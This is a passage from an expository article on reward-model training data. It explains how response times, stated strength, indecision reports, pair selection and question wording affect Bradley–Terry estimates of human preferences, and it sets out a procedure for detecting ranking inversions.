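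However, the method requires the relationship between felt lead and time to be the same for both pairs, which is doubtful when one pair is harder. In this model, extra noise at the same true gap makes the typical choice faster, but Shubatt and Yang's participants took longer on harder problems. If every choice between b and c took twice as long because the pair is hard, b's time would be 4 seconds and the method would rank a first, as the Bradley–Terry fit does.

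Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the method on two existing sets of choices between lotteries. In the larger set, 60 people chose from each of 20 pairs of lotteries 48 times. The researchers used the 8 pairs that contained a common reference lottery to predict choices in the other 12.

| Data | Correct predictions with response times | Best of four standard models |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people, 20 pairs | 76% | 60% |
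| 30 people, 10 pairs | 72% | 59% |

The four standard models estimated a person's attitude to risk within a fixed utility formula. None simply ranked the lotteries by how often people chose them over the reference, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the response times. When the researchers predicted choice rates instead, which required assuming the same noise distribution for every pair, one of the standard models did better than the response-time method in each dataset.

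### Average utility from anonymous annotators

Sawarni and colleagues estimate reward gaps by combining the two drift-diffusion formulas. If a choice of x counts as +1 and a choice of y as −1, then

v = b × average choice / average time

Most pairs of chatbot answers appear only once in the training data, so their average response time is unknown. The researchers train a network to predict it and use a loss function that small prediction errors barely affect. By their formulas, with b = 1, estimating a gap of 2 to a given accuracy takes about seven times as many choices without response times as with them. They tested the method on a public dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so they did not test how well it works with human response times.

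The method also assumes that all annotators share one reward function. In the earlier pooling example, where 60% of people prefer a by 3 and 40% prefer b by 6, the ratio favours a by 0.59, although b is better on average by 0.6. The ratio is an average of people's gaps weighted by how long they take to choose, and those who prefer a take longer because their preference is weaker.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by giving each choice its own weight:

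average gap = average of z × w(t)

Here z is +1 or −1 and t is the response time. They proved that exactly one smooth function w makes each person's expected contribution equal to that person's gap. For fast choices, w(t) is about b/t − 1/b, so a fast choice counts for much more than a slow one. In the pooling example, the estimate converges to the correct value, −0.6. The method needs only one choice from each annotator and no record of who they are.

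The threshold b is unknown, but the method can infer it from the fastest responses, because very fast choices are rarer when the threshold is higher. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, the method eventually finds an option with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1. Without response times, no method that uses one choice per person can guarantee a distortion below K (2.5 in the earlier example).

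Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They compared the estimated weights on money and delay with a target, the average of weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the target was about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a Bradley–Terry fit. The angles were about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so the Bradley–Terry fit was already close. Because the target was estimated from choices alone, it measured each person's weights in units of that person's own noise.

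Response times do not fully solve the problem of comparing preference strength between people. If someone's utility gap, threshold and random fluctuations were all half as large, their choices and response times would be the same. The supporters of b might therefore prefer it to a by only 3, in which case a would be better on average. Echenique and colleagues rule this out by assuming that everyone has the same threshold and fluctuations.

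### What else affects response times

Annotators must read two answers before comparing them, and long answers take longer to read whatever their quality. If everyone spends the same extra time reading, Echenique and colleagues' basic estimate of b grows without limit as data accumulate. They correct for a fixed reading time but leave randomly varying reading times to future work. To account for differences in length, they suggest adding length to the features that determine the gap.

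Annotators also differ in caution, and if their thresholds vary, the estimate of b approaches the lowest threshold in the group, even if nearly everyone's is higher. Developers can estimate b separately for groups they can identify, such as people using different interfaces, but not for an individual annotator who makes only one choice.

Distraction can make a strong preference look weak, because an annotator who stops to answer the phone takes longer to choose. Careless clicks may be worse, because faster choices get more weight. With b = 1, a choice at time 0.25 has a weight of about 3 and a click at time 0.05 has a weight of about 19, so a few accidental clicks could outweigh many careful choices.

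Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid some of these problems by using only the order of response times, and only within one annotator's choices. Suppose an annotator makes one choice quickly and another slowly. If s₁ and s₂ are the reward model's estimated gaps in favour of the chosen options, the training maximises

[e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1)] × [e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)]

The first factor is larger when the faster choice has the larger gap, and both factors are larger when the gaps are positive. With a single choice, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. In simulations where annotators differed in speed, the method matched a Bradley–Terry fit while using 61% to 83% of the data.

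Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on real data from MultiPref, in which 227 people compared chatbot answers, with four annotations per pair. Measuring preference strength by the annotators' agreement raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Response times did not help, perhaps because they also included the time annotators spent rating each answer's qualities and justifying their choices.

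Agreement is another measure of choice rates, so if skewed noise or a shared bias leads most people to choose the worse option, high agreement makes the reward model more confident in the wrong order.

Developers of language models mostly cannot use these methods on existing data. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets do not include response times, though recording them would be easy.

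### Stated strength and longer rankings

A developer can also ask annotators whether an answer is slightly or much better. In the pooling example, suppose the people who prefer a say "slightly better" and those who prefer b say "much better". If these labels count as 1 and 2, b is ahead by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which is the correct order. If "much better" counts as less than 1.5, a is ahead. The order can therefore depend on the numbers the developer assigns to the labels. People may also use the labels differently, as they do with rating scales. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, stated strength raised the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

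Annotators could instead compare the strength of two preferences. If someone prefers a to c more strongly than they prefer b to c, then a is better than b for that person, even if they never compare a and b directly. Under some further assumptions, enough of these comparisons determine a person's utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit.

Asking people to rank three or more options can also fill gaps in the data. A ranking of a, b and c includes the comparison of a with b that is missing when people compare each of them only with c. But seeing options together can change how people judge them, as in the attraction effect. One person's ranking also cannot contain a cycle, so it may hide an inconsistency that separate questions would reveal. Rankings also do not prevent inversions caused by pooling. If every annotator ranks the same options, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the resulting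 pairs still orders the options by Borda count.

### Permission to report indecision

Annotators who must pick one of two options may answer arbitrarily when they are torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people choosing which of two candidates should receive a benefit, based on five features of each candidate. A learning program assumed that the simulated people always followed the Bradley–Terry model, but when they were undecided they used a different rule. The program then used the weights it had learned to choose among five candidates:

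| Rule when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a fraction of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates. Most of the program's choices were good or nearly good, but a few could be very poor.

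When the simulated people could report indecision and the program used these reports, it usually learned faster than from forced choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. An undecided answer is informative because it suggests that the advantages of the two options are weak or roughly balanced. Also asking whether undecided people were torn or indifferent made almost no difference. Discarding undecided answers gave worse results because it removes the closest comparisons.

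Discarding undecided answers can be right if they come from people who have no view. In an earlier example, random answers from such people reversed the order of a and b, and leaving those answers out would restore it. The answer options should separate "about equal" from "I can't judge", because only the first is evidence about the gap between the options.

Flanigan and Si also point out that some preferences concern a pattern of decisions. Someone may want a system not to harm one group more often than another, but they cannot express this by answering a question about a single case.

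### Which pairs to ask about, and whom to ask

The simplest protection against an inversion through a common standard is to have people compare the two options directly. If 62 of 100 people choose b over a, that is 2.4 standard errors above an even split, so 100 choices are usually enough to detect a majority of that size. Developers can't collect direct comparisons for every pair of possible answers, but they can for the highest-scoring answers, which a trained system is most likely to produce.

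Pairing options at random prevents the developer's choice of pairs from favouring particular options, but near-duplicates still need lower weights, and pairs of different difficulty can still cause inversions. The options' positions on the screen should also be random. In the earlier example of position bias, this would raise the share choosing the better option from 48% to 64%, so the fit would rank that option first. Developers should also assign annotators to pairs at random, so that careful and careless people see the same mix of pairs.

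Asking the same person some questions twice, with the options' positions swapped and other questions in between, also helps to separate noise from disagreement. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's method needs many repetitions, which is practical for lotteries but less so for long chatbot answers that people would remember.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that noisier annotators can be more informative than careful ones. Someone with a noise scale of 0.5 chooses the better option more than 99% of the time whether the reward gap is 3 or 6. Someone with a noise scale of 2 chooses it 82% of the time when the gap is 3 and 95% when it is 6, so how often they err indicates the size of the gap. The paper's algorithm picks the annotator whose answer should improve the estimate most, but it assumes that each annotator's noise scale is known.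 If the assumed scales are wrong and the algorithm sends different pairs to different people, it could create the inversion that random assignment prevents.

### Leading annotators to choose as the model assumes

A developer can try to make people's choices fit the model instead of fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using clips of a vehicle moving on a grid. They wanted participants to judge the clips by either summed reward or regret, the two measures in the earlier van experiment.

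The researchers tried three methods. Showing participants each clip's summed reward or regret moved their choices significantly towards the corresponding model. This is impractical outside an experiment because the developer would already have to know the true reward. Training participants to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with ten people per group. When they trained people on one task and tested them on another, training in summed reward still had an effect, but training in regret did not. Participants trained in regret found it harder to stay focused, which suggests they were tired.

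The third method changed only the question. A control group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third group of nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both new questions shifted choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the effect of the immediate-outcomes question was statistically significant. In a version of the task with random events, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes significantly shifted choices towards regret instead.

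Choices that fit the model better did not always produce a better reward estimate. People trained to judge by summed reward did so more consistently, but a summed-reward model learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to aspects of the reward that cannot be inferred from such choices.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward. They could check the results because they had taught participants the reward. No such check exists for chatbot answers, and a new question may measure something else. An annotator might prefer an answer that reassures a patient when asked which has better immediate effects, but one that recommends a test when asked which shows better judgment. Both sets of choices could fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still rank the answers in opposite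 orders.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers, sometimes against their own judgment, when they believed the answers would train an AI system. They therefore compare preference data to survey responses, which depend partly on the questionnaire.

### A procedure for detecting an inversion

A developer who suspects that a reward model has two options, a and b, in the wrong order can make these checks, starting with the cheapest:

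| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the model with different weights on the pairs | The order depends on how often each pair appears | Which order is right |
| Collect direct comparisons of a and b | The fit contradicts the majority | Whether the majority is right |
| Add up the log-odds around triangles that include a and b | No set of scores fits the choices | Whether the misfit reversed this pair |
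| Ask the same people again, with positions swapped | Whether the cause is noise, position or disagreement | Biases that everyone shares and repeats |
| Change the wording, or ask for separate scores | The order depends on the question | Which question measures what people want |
| Compare the response times of the majority and the minority | The minority may have stronger preferences | Much, if the times include reading or other tasks |
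| Compare the order with an independent standard, such as a known correct answer or satisfaction after use | The estimate is inverted by that standard | Anything about options for which no standard exists |

Suppose a food company has 1,000 comparisons of its current recipe, c, with each of two new recipes, a and b, and the choice rates match the earlier example. The fit ranks a first. The company then collects 100 direct comparisons between a and b, and 62 people choose b. These are too few to change the fitted order when added to the existing data, but b ranks first if all three pairs get equal weight. The sum around the triangle is about six standard errors from zero, so the Bradley–Terry model is clearly false for these choices.

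The company now has good evidence that most people prefer b. If the other 38 people were much quicker to choose a, and chose it again when asked later, they may care more about the difference, and a could still be better on average. To find out, the company could serve both recipes for several weeks and record how satisfied people are with each.
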